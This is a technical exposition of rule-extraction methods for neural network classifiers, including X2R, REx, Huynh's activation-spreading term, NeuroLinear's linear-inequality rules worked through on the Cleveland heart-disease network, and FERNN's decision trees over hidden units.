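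| | Unit 2 below 0.05 | Unit 2 from 0.05 to 0.47 | Unit 2 at least 0.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 below 0.77 | Positive | Negative | Negative |
| Unit 1 at least 0.77 | Positive | Positive | Negative |

Kamruzzaman (2010) describes a later generator of the same type in *REx*. It takes an example that no rule covers yet and looks for the shortest condition that holds for this example but for no example from another class. It marks the examples that the new rule covers and repeats the search until every example is covered. Then it groups the rules by class, removes redundant ones and chooses a default.

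Applying these steps to the table reproduces X2R's rules. The rule for the top right cell needs only the condition "unit 2 at least 0.47", since both cells in that column are negative. The rule for the top middle cell must name both intervals, because its row and its column each contain a positive cell. Two more rules would cover the positive cells, but making "positive" the default removes the need for them. This leaves two rules for negative patients and a default, as Setiono and Liu report.

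Rules made in this way make no mistakes on the table if no cell contains examples of more than one class, because a rule can, if necessary, name the interval of every hidden unit and so cover only one cell. If a cell contains 40 examples of one class and 3 of another, any rule that covers it must get at least 3 wrong. Kamruzzaman therefore claims only that the error rate of REx's rules is no worse than the inconsistency rate of the data.

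This guarantee covers only cells that contain training examples. NeuroRule computes the network's output for every combination of clusters, including those that no example reaches. A rule generator that works from the examples has no class for an empty cell, so the predicted class there depends on which rule covers it. Grouping can also cause errors on unseen inputs in occupied cells, as discussed in the later section on testing.

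### When a few intervals are not enough

The number of cells is the product of the number of intervals for each hidden unit, so it grows quickly as units are added. With three intervals per unit, three units give 27 cells, but eight give 6,561. A training set of a thousand examples would leave most of those 6,561 cells empty.

Even with two hidden units, accurate rules can require many intervals if the activations spread evenly and the class depends on their sum. Suppose both activations are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and the network outputs class 1 when H₁ + H₂ > 0. The class boundary is a diagonal line across a square, while the intervals divide the square into a grid. With d equal intervals per unit, the line cuts d of the d² cells in half, and the rules are wrong on half of each, so the error rate is 1/(2d). Three intervals per unit give an error of about 17%, and an error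 of 1% takes 50 intervals per unit, or 2,500 cells.

Chi2 has a further weakness when the class depends on a combination of units, because it computes its statistic for one unit at a time. If class 1 means that exactly one of two activations is positive, neither activation alone predicts the class, so the statistic doesn't help in placing the boundaries. The no-conflict condition doesn't necessarily help either, since Chi2 can remove the important boundary in one unit while the other still has enough intervals to keep the examples apart. Liu and Setiono acknowledge that Chi2 may fail on such data.

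In *Rule Extraction from Neural Networks in Data Mining Applications*, Hruschka and Ebecken (1998) trained a network with eight hidden units to predict diabetes from medical records. The network classified 82.6% of the test examples correctly, but the rules they obtained by clustering its activations were right on only 41% of examples. Always answering "no diabetes" would have been right on 65%, since 500 of the 768 people in the data did not have diabetes. Hruschka and Ebecken attribute the rules' poor accuracy to the network's distributed representation, in which patterns over many units carried the information about the class.

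That explanation is plausible, but their procedure probably contributed to the failure. They adapted NeuroRule's algorithm to cluster the activations of each class separately, with a tolerance based on the standard deviation. The clustering steps they list don't include NeuroRule's accuracy check or its reduction of the tolerance. With those steps, the algorithm would have rejected a grouping that lost so much accuracy and tried again with a smaller tolerance. The resulting smaller clusters, however, might have produced too many rules to read.

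They also tried a decision tree on the activations of a second diabetes network, which had only three hidden units and was 78% accurate. The tree used thresholds on two of the units and gave a single rule plus a default, which together were 76.3% accurate. The difference between 41% and 76.3% suggests looking for thresholds that separate the classes, as FERNN does with information gain, but it isn't a clean comparison of clustering with trees because the networks and the test data differed.

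The extracted rules sometimes lost accuracy even when the network had few hidden units. Hruschka and Ebecken's network, which had two hidden units, classified fog as wet or dry with 89% accuracy on 1,509 weather observations from Rio de Janeiro's international airport. The rules extracted by clustering its hidden activations reached 80%. The network was equally accurate on both kinds of fog, but the rules correctly classified 83.5% of the wet cases and only 60% of the dry ones.

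### Training activations to lie further apart

Ordinary training gives a network no reason to arrange its activations in convenient groups. Huynh, in *Improving Rule Extraction from Neural Networks by Modifying Hidden Layer Representation*, changes the error function so that it rewards such an arrangement. Let aₚₖ be the activation of hidden unit k for example p. He adds the term

E₂ = −½ Σₚ Σ_q Σₖ (aₚₖ − a_qₖ)²,

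where p and q both run over all N training examples. Training then minimises αE + βE₂, where E is the usual squared error and the positive constants α and β add up to 1. Because of the minus sign, the total error falls as the activations for different examples move apart.

For each unit, half the double sum equals N² times the variance of its activations. Huynh uses sigmoid hidden units, whose activations lie between 0 and 1, so the variance is largest when half the examples are at 0 and half at 1. The term pushes activations above the unit's average towards 1 and those below it towards 0, and many units end up with just two intervals. Training requires only that average, not a comparison of all pairs of examples.

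Huynh then discretised the activations with Chi2 and used C4.5 to find rules that map the intervals to the classes. He compared networks trained with and without the new term, starting from the same random weights, and averaged the results over 100 runs for each data set.

| Data set | Rules without the term | Rules with the term | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 70.1 | 41.7 | 85.2% | 85.5% |
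| Yeast | 90.5 | 74.9 | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| Nursery | 191.7 | 136.8 | 87.9% | 87.5% |
| Splice | 567.4 | 267.8 | 92.0% | 90.4% |

The number of rules fell by about a sixth on the yeast data (protein locations in a cell) and by more than half on the splice data (boundaries in DNA sequences). Accuracy barely changed except on the splice data, where it dropped by 1.6 percentage points. The method failed on a fifth data set, for image segmentation, because accuracy fell as Huynh increased β to reduce the number of rules. The new term doesn't use the classes, so a large β can separate examples that belong together.

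The term can also make pruning less effective. On the splice data, about 240 of the 482 connections from inputs to hidden units survived pruning without it, and about 441 survived with it. Huynh considers this harmless for data with discrete inputs, because he uses C4.5, not the weights, to learn when each unit falls into each interval. A method that reads those conditions from the weights would have to handle nearly twice as many connections. 268 rules are still too many for a person to understand, and Huynh says that C4.5 produces fewer.

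## NeuroLinear: rules made of linear inequalities

After a method groups the hidden units' activations into intervals, its rules refer to those intervals, and each interval still needs a condition on the inputs. If a unit has a few binary inputs, NeuroRule can list every input pattern and find the interval each one produces. The values of a continuous input such as blood pressure can't all be listed, so NeuroLinear uses the unit's weights to write the condition as a linear inequality.

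### From an interval boundary to an inequality

Let z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b be a hidden unit's weighted sum and H = tanh(z) its activation. The hyperbolic tangent always increases, so every activation c between −1 and 1 comes from exactly one weighted sum. That sum is the inverse hyperbolic tangent of c:

tanh⁻¹(c) = ½ ln[(1 + c) / (1 − c)]

The activation is therefore below c exactly when the weighted sum is below tanh⁻¹(c). For an interval from c₁ up to c₂, the condition on the inputs is

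tanh⁻¹(c₁) ≤ w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b < tanh⁻¹(c₂).

For example, suppose a unit's weighted sum is 2x₁ − x₂ and one of its interval boundaries is 0.5. Since tanh⁻¹(0.5) = 0.55, the activation is below the boundary exactly when 2x₁ − x₂ < 0.55. The lowest and highest intervals each need only one such inequality.

This step is exact for every input, not just the training examples. If the finished rules disagree with the network, the cause must be the grouping, the rules over the intervals, or rounding. Rounding matters most for boundaries near −1 or 1. The inverse is 2.65 for 0.99 but 2.99 for 0.995, so rounding a boundary to two decimals can noticeably shift the inequality.

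The points where the weighted sum equals the threshold form a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) that divides the input space into two half-spaces. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) defines oblique rules as combinations of half-spaces. By that definition, every propositional rule is also oblique, but a condition such as x₁ ≤ x₂ is oblique and not propositional.

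The boundaries from one hidden unit are all parallel, because they share the same weights and differ only in the threshold. The rules from a network with four hidden units therefore have boundaries in at most four directions, however many rules there are.

El Mekkaoui and colleagues list several methods that, like NeuroLinear, describe hidden units by inequalities. These methods are for networks with one hidden layer, and they differ in how they get from the hidden units to the classes. Some test combinations of activations, while others use Boolean functions or decision trees. El Mekkaoui and colleagues also describe ERENNR, which replaces the conditions on hidden units with ranges of input values taken from the examples. Ranges are easier to read than inequalities, but they can't follow a slanted boundary exactly.

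### Keeping continuous inputs continuous

Setiono and Liu's earlier algorithm worked only with binary inputs. For data with continuous attributes, they used ChiMerge to divide each attribute into intervals before training the network on binary codes for those intervals. The rules were easy to translate back because each condition covered a range of a single attribute, but this also meant that every boundary was parallel to an axis.

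Dividing the inputs before training also discards information. If one interval covers blood pressures from 120 to 140, the network receives the same input for 121 and 139 and can't learn to distinguish them. ChiMerge chooses the cut-offs for each attribute separately, so it doesn't account for interactions between attributes.

NeuroLinear trains on the continuous values and discretises only the hidden activations. Each cut-off then applies to a weighted sum of several attributes, with weights that the network learned from the data. This makes the conditions harder to read.

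### The heart-disease network

Setiono and Liu demonstrated the method on records of heart patients from Cleveland. They used 297 of the 303 patients, leaving out the six with missing values. Each patient has five continuous and eight discrete attributes, which take up 25 network inputs, and a constant 26th input supplies the bias. With four hidden units and one output unit, the network began with 26 × 4 + 4 = 108 connections.

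They trained it on a randomly chosen 90% of the patients. After pruning, two hidden units and ten connections remained. The pruned network correctly classified 230 of the 267 training patients (86.14%) and 24 of the 30 test patients (80%).

Hidden unit 1 has a single input, I₂, which is 0 for a woman and 1 for a man. Hidden unit 2 has seven inputs. Neither unit kept its bias, so the weighted sums are

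z₁ = 1.03 I₂

z₂ = 0.90 I₄ + 1.76 I₆ − 1.35 I₇ − 0.61 I₁₄ − 1.73 I₁₅ + 0.84 I₁₈ + 1.28 I₂₂

Two of these inputs are continuous, and the others are binary. In the public documentation of the data, I₇ corresponds to resting blood pressure and I₁₅ to ST depression, a change in the electrocardiogram during exercise. Setiono and Liu rescaled both to run from 0 to 1.

As described in the previous section, Chi2 divides unit 1's activations at 0.77 and unit 2's at 0.05 and 0.47. Let i be the number of the interval for unit 1 and j the number for unit 2, counting from the lowest. X2R's rules classify a patient as negative if j = 3, or if i = 1 and j = 2, and as positive otherwise.

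The inverse hyperbolic tangents of the boundaries are 1.02 for unit 1, and 0.05 and 0.51 for unit 2. The condition i = 1 becomes 1.03 I₂ < 1.02, which holds only when I₂ = 0, that is, when the patient is a woman. For unit 2, j = 1 means z₂ < 0.05, j = 2 means 0.05 ≤ z₂ < 0.51, and j = 3 means z₂ ≥ 0.51.

The last step restores the original units. Let C₄ be the blood pressure, which ranges from 94 to 200 in the data, and C₁₀ the ST depression, which ranges from 0 to 6.2. Then I₇ = (C₄ − 94)/106 and I₁₅ = C₁₀/6.2. Setiono and Liu substitute these expressions and rescale each inequality so that the coefficient of C₄ is −1:

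- Rule 1: if 71.02 I₄ + 138.20 I₆ − C₄ − 47.83 I₁₄ − 21.87 C₁₀ + 65.93 I₁₈ + 100.36 I₂₂ ≥ −53.95, then negative.
- Rule 2: if I₂ = 0 and the same sum is at least −90.07 but below −53.95, then negative.
- Default: positive.

These rules have the same accuracy as the pruned network on both the training and the test patients.

The rules are easier to follow with the continuous attributes on one side. Call C₄ + 21.87 C₁₀ the patient's score. The patient is negative if the score is no higher than a threshold, which depends on the discrete attributes:

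| Patient | Effect on the threshold |
|---|---|
| Man with all other discrete inputs at 0 | starts at 53.95 |
| Woman (I₂ = 0) | +36.12 |
| Non-anginal chest pain (I₄ = 1) | +71.02 |
| Typical angina (I₆ = 1) | +138.20 |
| Angina brought on by exercise (I₁₄ = 1) | −47.83 |
| Upward-sloping ST segment during exercise (I₁₈ = 1) | +65.93 |
| No major vessel coloured under fluoroscopy (I₂₂ = 1) | +100.36 |

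Take a patient with I₂₂ = 1, the other discrete inputs apart from sex at 0, a blood pressure of 150 and an ST depression of 1. The rescaled inputs are I₇ = 56/106 = 0.528 and I₁₅ = 1/6.2 = 0.161, so

z₂ = 1.28 − 1.35 × 0.528 − 1.73 × 0.161 = 0.29.

This lies between 0.05 and 0.51, so j = 2, and the rules classify the patient as negative if a woman and positive if a man. The table gives the same answer, since the score of 150 + 21.87 = 171.87 is below the woman's threshold of 190.43 but above the man's threshold of 154.31. With the same ST depression, the man would be negative at a blood pressure of 132, and the woman would be positive at 169.

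The woman's boundary also shows that one oblique condition can replace many propositional rules. Her blood-pressure limit falls linearly from 190 to 94 mmHg as ST depression rises from 0 to 4.4. Propositional rules could approximate this line by setting a fixed limit for each range of ST depression. With ranges one unit wide, that takes five rules, and the limit is wrong by up to 11 mmHg. Keeping the error below 2 mmHg would take 25 rules.

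### What the thresholds mean for actual patients

Setiono and Liu argue that the form of these rules allows a useful analysis. Once the discrete attributes are fixed, only the score C₄ + 21.87 C₁₀ and a threshold remain. In their base case, where all the relevant discrete inputs are 0, a woman is classified as negative if her score is at most 90.07. They say that an otherwise identical man is classified as positive if his score exceeds 53.95.

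Neither threshold affects any patient in the data, because the lowest blood pressure is 94 and ST depression is never below 0, so every score is at least 94. The negative rules for the base case therefore never fire, and every base-case patient is classified as positive whatever their sex, blood pressure or ST depression. The network's weights lead to the same conclusion, since with the discrete inputs at 0, z₂ = −1.35 I₇ − 1.73 I₁₅, which can't be positive and so can't reach 0.05.

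The paper also counts 24 combinations of the discrete inputs: two values each for I₂, I₁₄ and I₁₈, and three possible pairs for I₄ and I₆. This count appears to omit I₂₂, which doubles the total to 48. Scores in the data can range from 94 to about 336. Given that range, six of the 48 combinations set a threshold too low for any patient to be negative, and three set one too high for any patient to be positive. In the other 39, the class depends on blood pressure and ST depression.

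Typical angina raises the threshold more than anything else in the table, so under these rules it counts as evidence against heart disease, compared with atypical angina or no chest pain. A doctor would probably find this surprising. The rules can't explain the pattern, but it may reflect how patients came to be in the data, since someone without chest pain may have needed other warning signs to be examined.

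Setiono and Liu say that rules from C4.5 don't allow this kind of analysis, because a decision tree can test any attribute at any point. That is a fair contrast with trees, but simpler linear methods allow the same analysis. The two heart-disease rules are in fact equivalent to one inequality:

if z₂ − 0.46 I₂ ≥ 0.05, then negative.

For a woman this reduces to z₂ ≥ 0.05, and for a man to z₂ ≥ 0.51. Logistic regression can represent exactly the same boundary without a hidden layer, although the hidden layer may have helped training find these weights. A network would have a real advantage if several hidden units depended on continuous attributes, because its rules could then combine boundaries in different directions.

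The rules in this example also differ slightly from the network. For a woman, the activation of unit 1 is tanh(0) = 0. The output unit has no bias, so the network's answer depends only on the sign of unit 2's activation, and the answer changes from negative to positive when z₂ falls below 0. The rules' answer changes at 0.05 instead, because Chi2 set that boundary from the training activations without using the output weights.

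If the woman in the worked example had a blood pressure of 170, z₂ would be 0.03, and the network would classify her as negative but the rules would classify her as positive. The network and the rules disagree whenever a woman's score falls within a narrow band, about 4 mmHg wide. These disagreements didn't change the number of correct answers on either the training or the test patients.

### Comparison with C4.5rules

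Setiono and Liu compared NeuroLinear with C4.5rules on five public data sets. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats until each part has been the test set once. They ran the whole procedure ten times for NeuroLinear, which gave 100 networks per data set, each starting with four hidden units and random weights. They ran it once for C4.5rules, with default settings.

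| Data set | Accuracy, C4.5rules | Accuracy, NeuroLinear | Rules, C4.5rules | Rules, NeuroLinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 84.22% | 83.64% | 14.60 | 6.60 |
| Boston housing | 83.81% | 80.60% | 15.20 | 3.05 |
| Cleveland heart disease | 75.45% | 78.15% | 12.90 | 5.69 |
| Wisconsin breast cancer | 95.28% | 95.73% | 8.90 | 2.89 |
| Sonar | 85.61% | 85.39% | 9.70 | 7.03 |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. The smallest p-value was 0.24, so differences at least this large would be fairly common even if the methods were equally accurate. The methods may still differ, however. On the Boston housing data, NeuroLinear's rules were 3.2 percentage points less accurate, and the results varied so much between test sets that a real difference of that size could easily have gone undetected.

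NeuroLinear produced significantly fewer rules on all five data sets (p ≤ 0.0003). These p-values are probably too small, because repeated cross-validation reuses the same examples, so the 100 results aren't independent. But a gap as large as 15.20 rules against 3.05 is unlikely to be due to chance.

The number of rules also varied a lot between networks. For Boston housing, the standard deviation was 3.23, which is larger than the mean, so some networks must have produced at least seven rules. For heart disease, the average was 5.69 rules, so the worked example, with two rules and a default, was simpler than average.

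Counting rules favors NeuroLinear because it ignores the length of each inequality. Rule 1 in the heart-disease example has seven coefficients and a threshold, yet it counts as one rule, just like "if age ≤ 50, then negative". A single inequality for the sonar data could in principle include all 60 continuous attributes, and Setiono and Liu don't report how many the inequalities contained. A measure like the total number of coefficients and thresholds would have been fairer.

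NeuroLinear's rules also reuse the same weighted sums, an advantage that the rule count doesn't reflect. Rules 1 and 2 both depend on z₂, so a reader has to understand only one set of coefficients to follow both. Each network in the experiments had at most four hidden units, so no rule set could contain more than four different weighted sums.

Setiono and Liu's conference paper describes the fidelity of the rules as high but gives no figure. The published accuracies still set limits on the fidelity. With two classes, exactly one is right whenever the rules and the network disagree, so the share of disagreements is at least the difference between their accuracies and at most the sum of their error rates.

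| Data set | Accuracy of pruned networks | Accuracy of rules | Lowest possible fidelity | Highest possible fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 83.84% | 83.64% | 67.5% | 99.8% |
| Boston housing | 81.52% | 80.60% | 62.1% | 99.1% |
| Cleveland heart disease | 78.92% | 78.15% | 57.1% | 99.2% |
| Wisconsin breast cancer | 94.57% | 95.73% | 90.3% | 98.8% |
| Sonar | 88.63% | 85.39% | 74.0% | 96.8% |

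Fidelity is certain to be above 90% only on the breast-cancer data. The true values are probably well above the lower limits, because fidelity would be that low only if the rules and the network never made the same mistake. On the sonar data, however, the rules must have disagreed with the networks on at least 3.2% of the test examples on average.

Setiono and Liu attribute the differences in accuracy to the shape of the boundaries. The rules' boundaries are made of flat pieces, while a network's can curve. Each flat piece marks where a single hidden unit crosses from one interval to another. The network's boundary lies where the weighted sum of all its hidden activations is zero, and it usually curves when several units depend on continuous inputs. Curvature can't explain the mismatch in the heart-disease example, since only unit 2 depends on continuous inputs there and the network's boundary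 is straight.

### Whether people can read an inequality

Setiono later co-wrote a review that was less enthusiastic about oblique conditions. In *Computational Intelligence Methods for Rule-Based Data Understanding*, Duch, Setiono and Żurada (2004) warn that combining input features makes rules hard to understand, and call it "mixing apples with oranges". The heart-disease score does this when it adds a blood pressure to 21.87 times an ST depression. A reader needs arithmetic to check Rule 1, but can check "blood pressure above 150" at a glance.

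They still see a reason to use slanted boundaries. When the classes lie at an angle to the axes, letting the boundaries slant may help more than softening them with fuzzy rules. In their view, designing a rule-based system always involves a compromise between flexible boundaries and comprehensible rules.

Examples in the same review show that the accuracy gained from a slanted boundary depends on the data. In the diabetes data, which covers 768 patients, a single hyperplane separates the classes almost as well as any method can. The best result the review cites from a large comparison of classifiers is about 77.7%, from a linear statistical method. Two propositional rules reached 75.3% in cross-validation, which is not a statistically meaningful difference from that result. A single propositional rule reached 74.9%, although it identified only 122 of the 268 people with diabetes.

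Duch and colleagues report that adding linear combinations of inputs to a fuzzy rule system didn't improve its accuracy of about 76% on records of four liver and gallbladder disorders. On sensor data from the space shuttle, 17 propositional rules with axis-parallel boundaries made only one error on 14,500 test records, so an oblique method could hardly have done better.

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011) reports an experiment on readability in which people solved problems using decision tables, binary decision trees, propositional rules or oblique rules. Decision tables did significantly better on accuracy, response time and confidence in the answers, and participants found them the easiest to use. This suggests that a rule's layout matters as well as its logical form. For instance, the heart-disease inequality is easier to use as a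 table of thresholds than as a sum of seven terms.

Another way to make oblique rules more readable is never to mix discrete and continuous attributes in one condition, as in the algorithm presented in *Recursive Neural Network Rule Extraction for Data With Mixed Attributes* (Setiono, Baesens and Mues, 2008). A rule of this form for the heart data might be "if the patient is a woman with typical angina and C₄ + 21.87 C₁₀ ≤ 228, then negative". Each part has a clear meaning, and the inequality has only two terms. Setiono and Liu's case-by-case analysis produces rules of the same form, but it takes 48 of them to cover every case from Rules 1 and 2.

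### Oblique decision trees from a network

The conversion from activation to inequality also works for decision trees. Setiono and Liu (1999), in *A connectionist approach to generating oblique decision trees*, train and prune a network and then grow a tree on its hidden activations. Each node compares one activation with a cut-off. They then replace each comparison with the matching inequality on the inputs, which produces an oblique decision tree.

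The heart-disease rules can be written as a tree. Its root tests unit 1, which amounts to checking whether the patient is a woman. The next node tests whether z₂ ≥ 0.05 for women and whether z₂ ≥ 0.51 for men. The tree classifies patients who meet their threshold as negative and the rest as positive.

Using a network avoids a difficult search. A program that grows an ordinary tree can try every useful cut-off for every attribute, which for 267 patients and five continuous attributes means at most 5 × 266 = 1,330 cut-offs. But a linear inequality over the same five attributes can divide the patients in nearly 11 billion ways, far too many to try at each node. Once training has fixed the weights of two hidden units, the program only has to try 2 × 266 = 532 cut-offs. The tree can use only the weighted sums that the network learned, so a poorly trained network leads to a poor tree.

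*A connectionist approach to generating oblique decision trees* reports that its trees kept the networks' high accuracy on a wide range of problems. They were also smaller and more accurate than ordinary trees and than oblique trees built by other methods. This claim is stronger than the one for NeuroLinear, which produced fewer rules than C4.5rules but was not significantly more accurate. However, tree size, like the number of rules, is a weak measure of simplicity, because a node with a seven-term inequality counts the same as a node that tests one attribute.

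## FERNN: a decision tree over hidden units, without retraining

NeuroLinear's inequalities are short because its pruning loop removes most of the network's connections, but the loop retrains the network after each round of deletions. Setiono and Leow's *Generating rules from trained network using fast pruning* (1999) describes FERNN (Fast Extraction of Rules from Neural Networks), which avoids this retraining. FERNN trains the network once, then removes connections without changing the remaining weights.

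Retraining takes a lot of computation even on a small problem. Computing the outputs of NeuroRule's unpruned network once for all its training examples takes 356,000 multiplications, and each round of pruning repeats this calculation many times.

*Rule Extraction using Artificial Neural Networks* (2010) describes FERNN as a method for extracting rules from classifiers with a single hidden layer. FERNN is easy to confuse with REFANN, a method for networks that predict a number instead of a class. Setiono, Leow and Thong published REFANN in *Opening the Neural Network Black Box* (2000), the same year as the journal version of FERNN.

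The method has four steps:

1. Train a fully connected network with a penalty on its weights.
2. Record every hidden unit's activation for each training example. Find the units and thresholds that best separate the classes, and use them to grow a decision tree.
3. For each hidden unit in the tree, keep the input connections with large weights and drop the others.
4. Replace each comparison in the tree with a condition on the remaining inputs, and write one rule for each path.

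FERNN can skip retraining because it needs to preserve much less than NeuroRule's pruning loop does. NeuroRule's pruned network still has to produce the right outputs, so retraining has to repair the damage from deletions. FERNN replaces the output layer with a decision tree, so a hidden unit only has to keep each example on the correct side of a threshold. If the threshold is 0.3, an activation can move from 0.5 to 0.9 without affecting the tree.

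### Entropy and information gain

FERNN chooses hidden units and thresholds by information gain, a measure that decision-tree programs such as C4.5 also use. It is based on entropy, which measures how mixed the classes are in a set of examples. If a set D contains k classes and pⱼ is the share of examples in class j, its entropy in bits is

I(D) = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₖ log₂ pₖ),

where a class with no examples contributes zero. A set with only one class has an entropy of 0. With two classes, the entropy is 1 when they are equally common and 0.47 when one makes up 90% of the examples.

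A threshold on a hidden unit divides D into a lower set A and an upper set B. The information gain is the entropy before the split minus the average entropy after it, weighted by the size of each set:

gain = I(D) − (|A|/|D|) I(A) − (|B|/|D|) I(B)

Suppose ten training examples produce these activations in one hidden unit:

| Activation | −0.95 | −0.82 | −0.64 | −0.20 | −0.08 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
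|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each class has five examples, so the entropy is 1. There are nine places to split, one between each pair of neighbours. With the threshold halfway between them, the gains are:

| Threshold | Below (class 0, class 1) | Above (class 0, class 1) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.885 | 1, 0 | 4, 5 | 0.108 |
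| −0.73 | 2, 0 | 3, 5 | 0.236 |
| −0.42 | 3, 0 | 2, 5 | 0.396 |
| −0.14 | 3, 1 | 2, 4 | 0.125 |
| 0.035 | 4, 1 | 1, 4 | 0.278 |
| 0.24 | 4, 2 | 1, 3 | 0.125 |
| 0.425 | 4, 3 | 1, 2 | 0.035 |
| 0.655 | 5, 3 | 0, 2 | 0.236 |
| 0.865 | 5, 4 | 0, 1 | 0.108 |

The best threshold is −0.42. The three examples below it all belong to class 0, so their entropy is 0. The seven above it, two of class 0 and five of class 1, have an entropy of 0.863. The gain is 1 − 0.7 × 0.863 = 0.396.

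Assigning each side to its more common class gives two errors whether the threshold is 0.035 or −0.42. Information gain is higher at −0.42 because one side then needs no further splitting. Another hidden unit may separate the classes on the other side.

The gain depends on the order of the activations but not on the distances between them. The hyperbolic tangent is increasing, so a unit's weighted sums are in the same order as its activations and give the same splits. *Instance-based method to extract rules from neural networks* treats each unit in the first hidden layer as a linear classifier, projects the training data onto it and computes information gain from the resulting weighted sums. This is meant to reduce the computation that rule extraction needs.

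According to *RGANN* (2010), FERNN divides each relevant unit's activations into two subintervals, whereas Chi2 may leave many more. Finding FERNN's thresholds also takes little computation. With four hidden units and 1,000 examples, there are at most 4 × 999 = 3,996 thresholds to compare at the root of the tree, and each comparison only involves counting classes.

### From splits to a tree, and from paths to rules

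The tree's root uses the hidden unit and threshold with the highest gain over all the training examples. This splits the examples into two subsets, and the procedure repeats on any subset that still contains more than one class. FERNN can discard any hidden unit that the tree never uses, along with all its connections.

The example network from the beginning, with three binary inputs and two hidden units, assigns three of the eight possible inputs to class 1, so the entropy at the root is 0.954. The best threshold for each unit is zero, which gives a gain of 0.549 for H₁ and 0.204 for H₂, so the root tests H₁. All four inputs with a negative H₁ belong to class 0, so that branch ends there. Of the other four, three belong to class 1 and one to class 0, and testing whether H₂ is negative separates the two classes.

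The finished tree has three paths, and each path becomes a rule:

- If H₁ < 0, then class 0.
- If H₁ ≥ 0 and H₂ ≥ 0, then class 0.
- If H₁ ≥ 0 and H₂ < 0, then class 1.

The inverse hyperbolic tangent turns each comparison into a linear inequality, as in NeuroLinear. The third rule becomes "if 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ ≥ 3 and 2x₁ − 2x₃ < 1, then class 1", the same condition that the earlier step-by-step extraction produced.

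Every input follows exactly one path through the tree, so the rules can't contradict each other and don't need a default class. The tree also has fewer leaves than there are combinations of intervals. In this example, high and low activations form four combinations, but the tree has only three leaves because H₂ doesn't matter when H₁ is negative. The difference can be much larger in a network with more hidden units.

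Information gain, like Chi2, considers one hidden unit at a time. Chi2 has trouble when the class depends on a combination of units, but a tree that learns the network's own predictions can always find a split with positive gain at a node that contains both classes. With a single output unit, the network chooses class 1 when v₁H₁ + … + vₕHₕ + c is positive, so the average of this sum at such a node must be higher for class 1 than for class 0. At least one unit's average activation must then differ between the classes, and some threshold on that unit has a positive gain. This argument doesn't apply to the true classes, because the network may misclassify some examples.

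A positive gain can still be very small. If the output depends on a sum of several evenly spread activations, the tree may need many leaves to match the network closely, just as a grid of intervals needs many cells.

### When small weights can be dropped safely

The tree specifies which side of a threshold a hidden unit's activation must be on, and the next step is to decide which inputs matter for that. Suppose the unit's inputs lie between 0 and 1, and its weighted sum is split into a kept part and a dropped part. Let P be the sum of the positive weights in the dropped part, and N the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones. The dropped part then always lies between −N and P.

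If the kept part of the weighted sum is above the threshold by more than N, the dropped part can't bring the sum below the threshold. If the kept part is below the threshold by more than P, the dropped part can't raise the sum above it. Dropping the connections is safe when every possible input meets one of these conditions, because no input can then move to the other side of the threshold.

For example, a unit might have six binary inputs, no bias, and weights of 4, −3, 2.5, 0.1, −0.05 and 0.08. Its threshold is 1.2 on the weighted sum, or about 0.834 on the activation. The last three weights are candidates for dropping. Together they shift the sum by between −0.05 and 0.1 + 0.08 = 0.18.

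| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | 4x₁ − 3x₂ + 2.5x₃ | Range of the full sum | Side of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 to 0.18 | Below |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.45 to 2.68 | Above |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −3 | −3.05 to −2.82 | Below |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.55 to −0.32 | Below |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3.95 to 4.18 | Above |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 6.5 | 6.45 to 6.68 | Above |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 to 1.18 | Below |
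| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.45 to 3.68 | Above |

The kept sums closest to the threshold are 1, which is 0.2 below it, and 2.5, which is 1.3 above it. The dropped terms can raise a sum by at most 0.18 and lower it by at most 0.05, so dropping them moves none of the 64 possible inputs across the threshold. The condition "4x₁ − 3x₂ + 2.5x₃ > 1.2" is therefore exactly equivalent to the original one with six terms. The eight rows are also enough to rewrite the condition in disjunctive normal form.

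The margin on the lower side is only 0.02. If the last weight were 0.11 instead of 0.08, the upward shift could reach 0.21 and the test would fail. Dropping the three connections would then move one input to the other side of the split. That input has x₁, x₂, x₄ and x₆ equal to 1 and the other two equal to 0.

### Moving the threshold

The safety condition is less strict if the tree's threshold can move. The threshold can lie anywhere between the closest activations on either side, because every position in that gap splits the training examples the same way.

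Let L be the highest weighted sum on the lower side and U the lowest on the upper side. After the deletions, the kept part of the sum is at most L + N for examples on the lower side and at least U − P for those on the upper side. A threshold still fits between the two groups if L + N is less than U − P, which means that the total size of the dropped weights, N + P, is less than the gap U − L.

For the six-weight unit, the gap runs from 1.18 to 2.45. The absolute values of the three small weights sum to 0.23, so these weights could have been several times as large without mixing the two sides, provided the threshold could move. In the example with ten activations, the threshold of −0.42 lies between activations of −0.64 and −0.20. These correspond to weighted sums of about −0.76 and −0.20, a gap of 0.56.

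The width of the gap matters a lot with continuous inputs. If the weighted sums of 1,000 examples are evenly spread between −3 and 3, neighbouring sums are only about 0.006 apart. A single connection with a weight of 0.01 would fail the test, and a useful reduction would have to allow some examples to change sides of the threshold. Information gain uses only the order of the activations, so it doesn't favour thresholds in wide gaps. When the gaps are this narrow, an extraction method has to balance shorter conditions against more disagreements with the network.

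When L and U come from training examples, the test also guarantees nothing about other inputs, because a new example may fall inside the gap, where the original and reduced conditions can give different answers. The table for the six-weight unit gives a stronger guarantee because it covers every possible input.

### Why the size of a weight is not enough

Setiono and Leow say they select connections by the magnitude of their weights, treating large weights as relevant. This is sensible when a penalty has pushed the unnecessary weights close to zero. But a weight's size is informative only relative to the distance from the threshold and the other weights that might combine with it.

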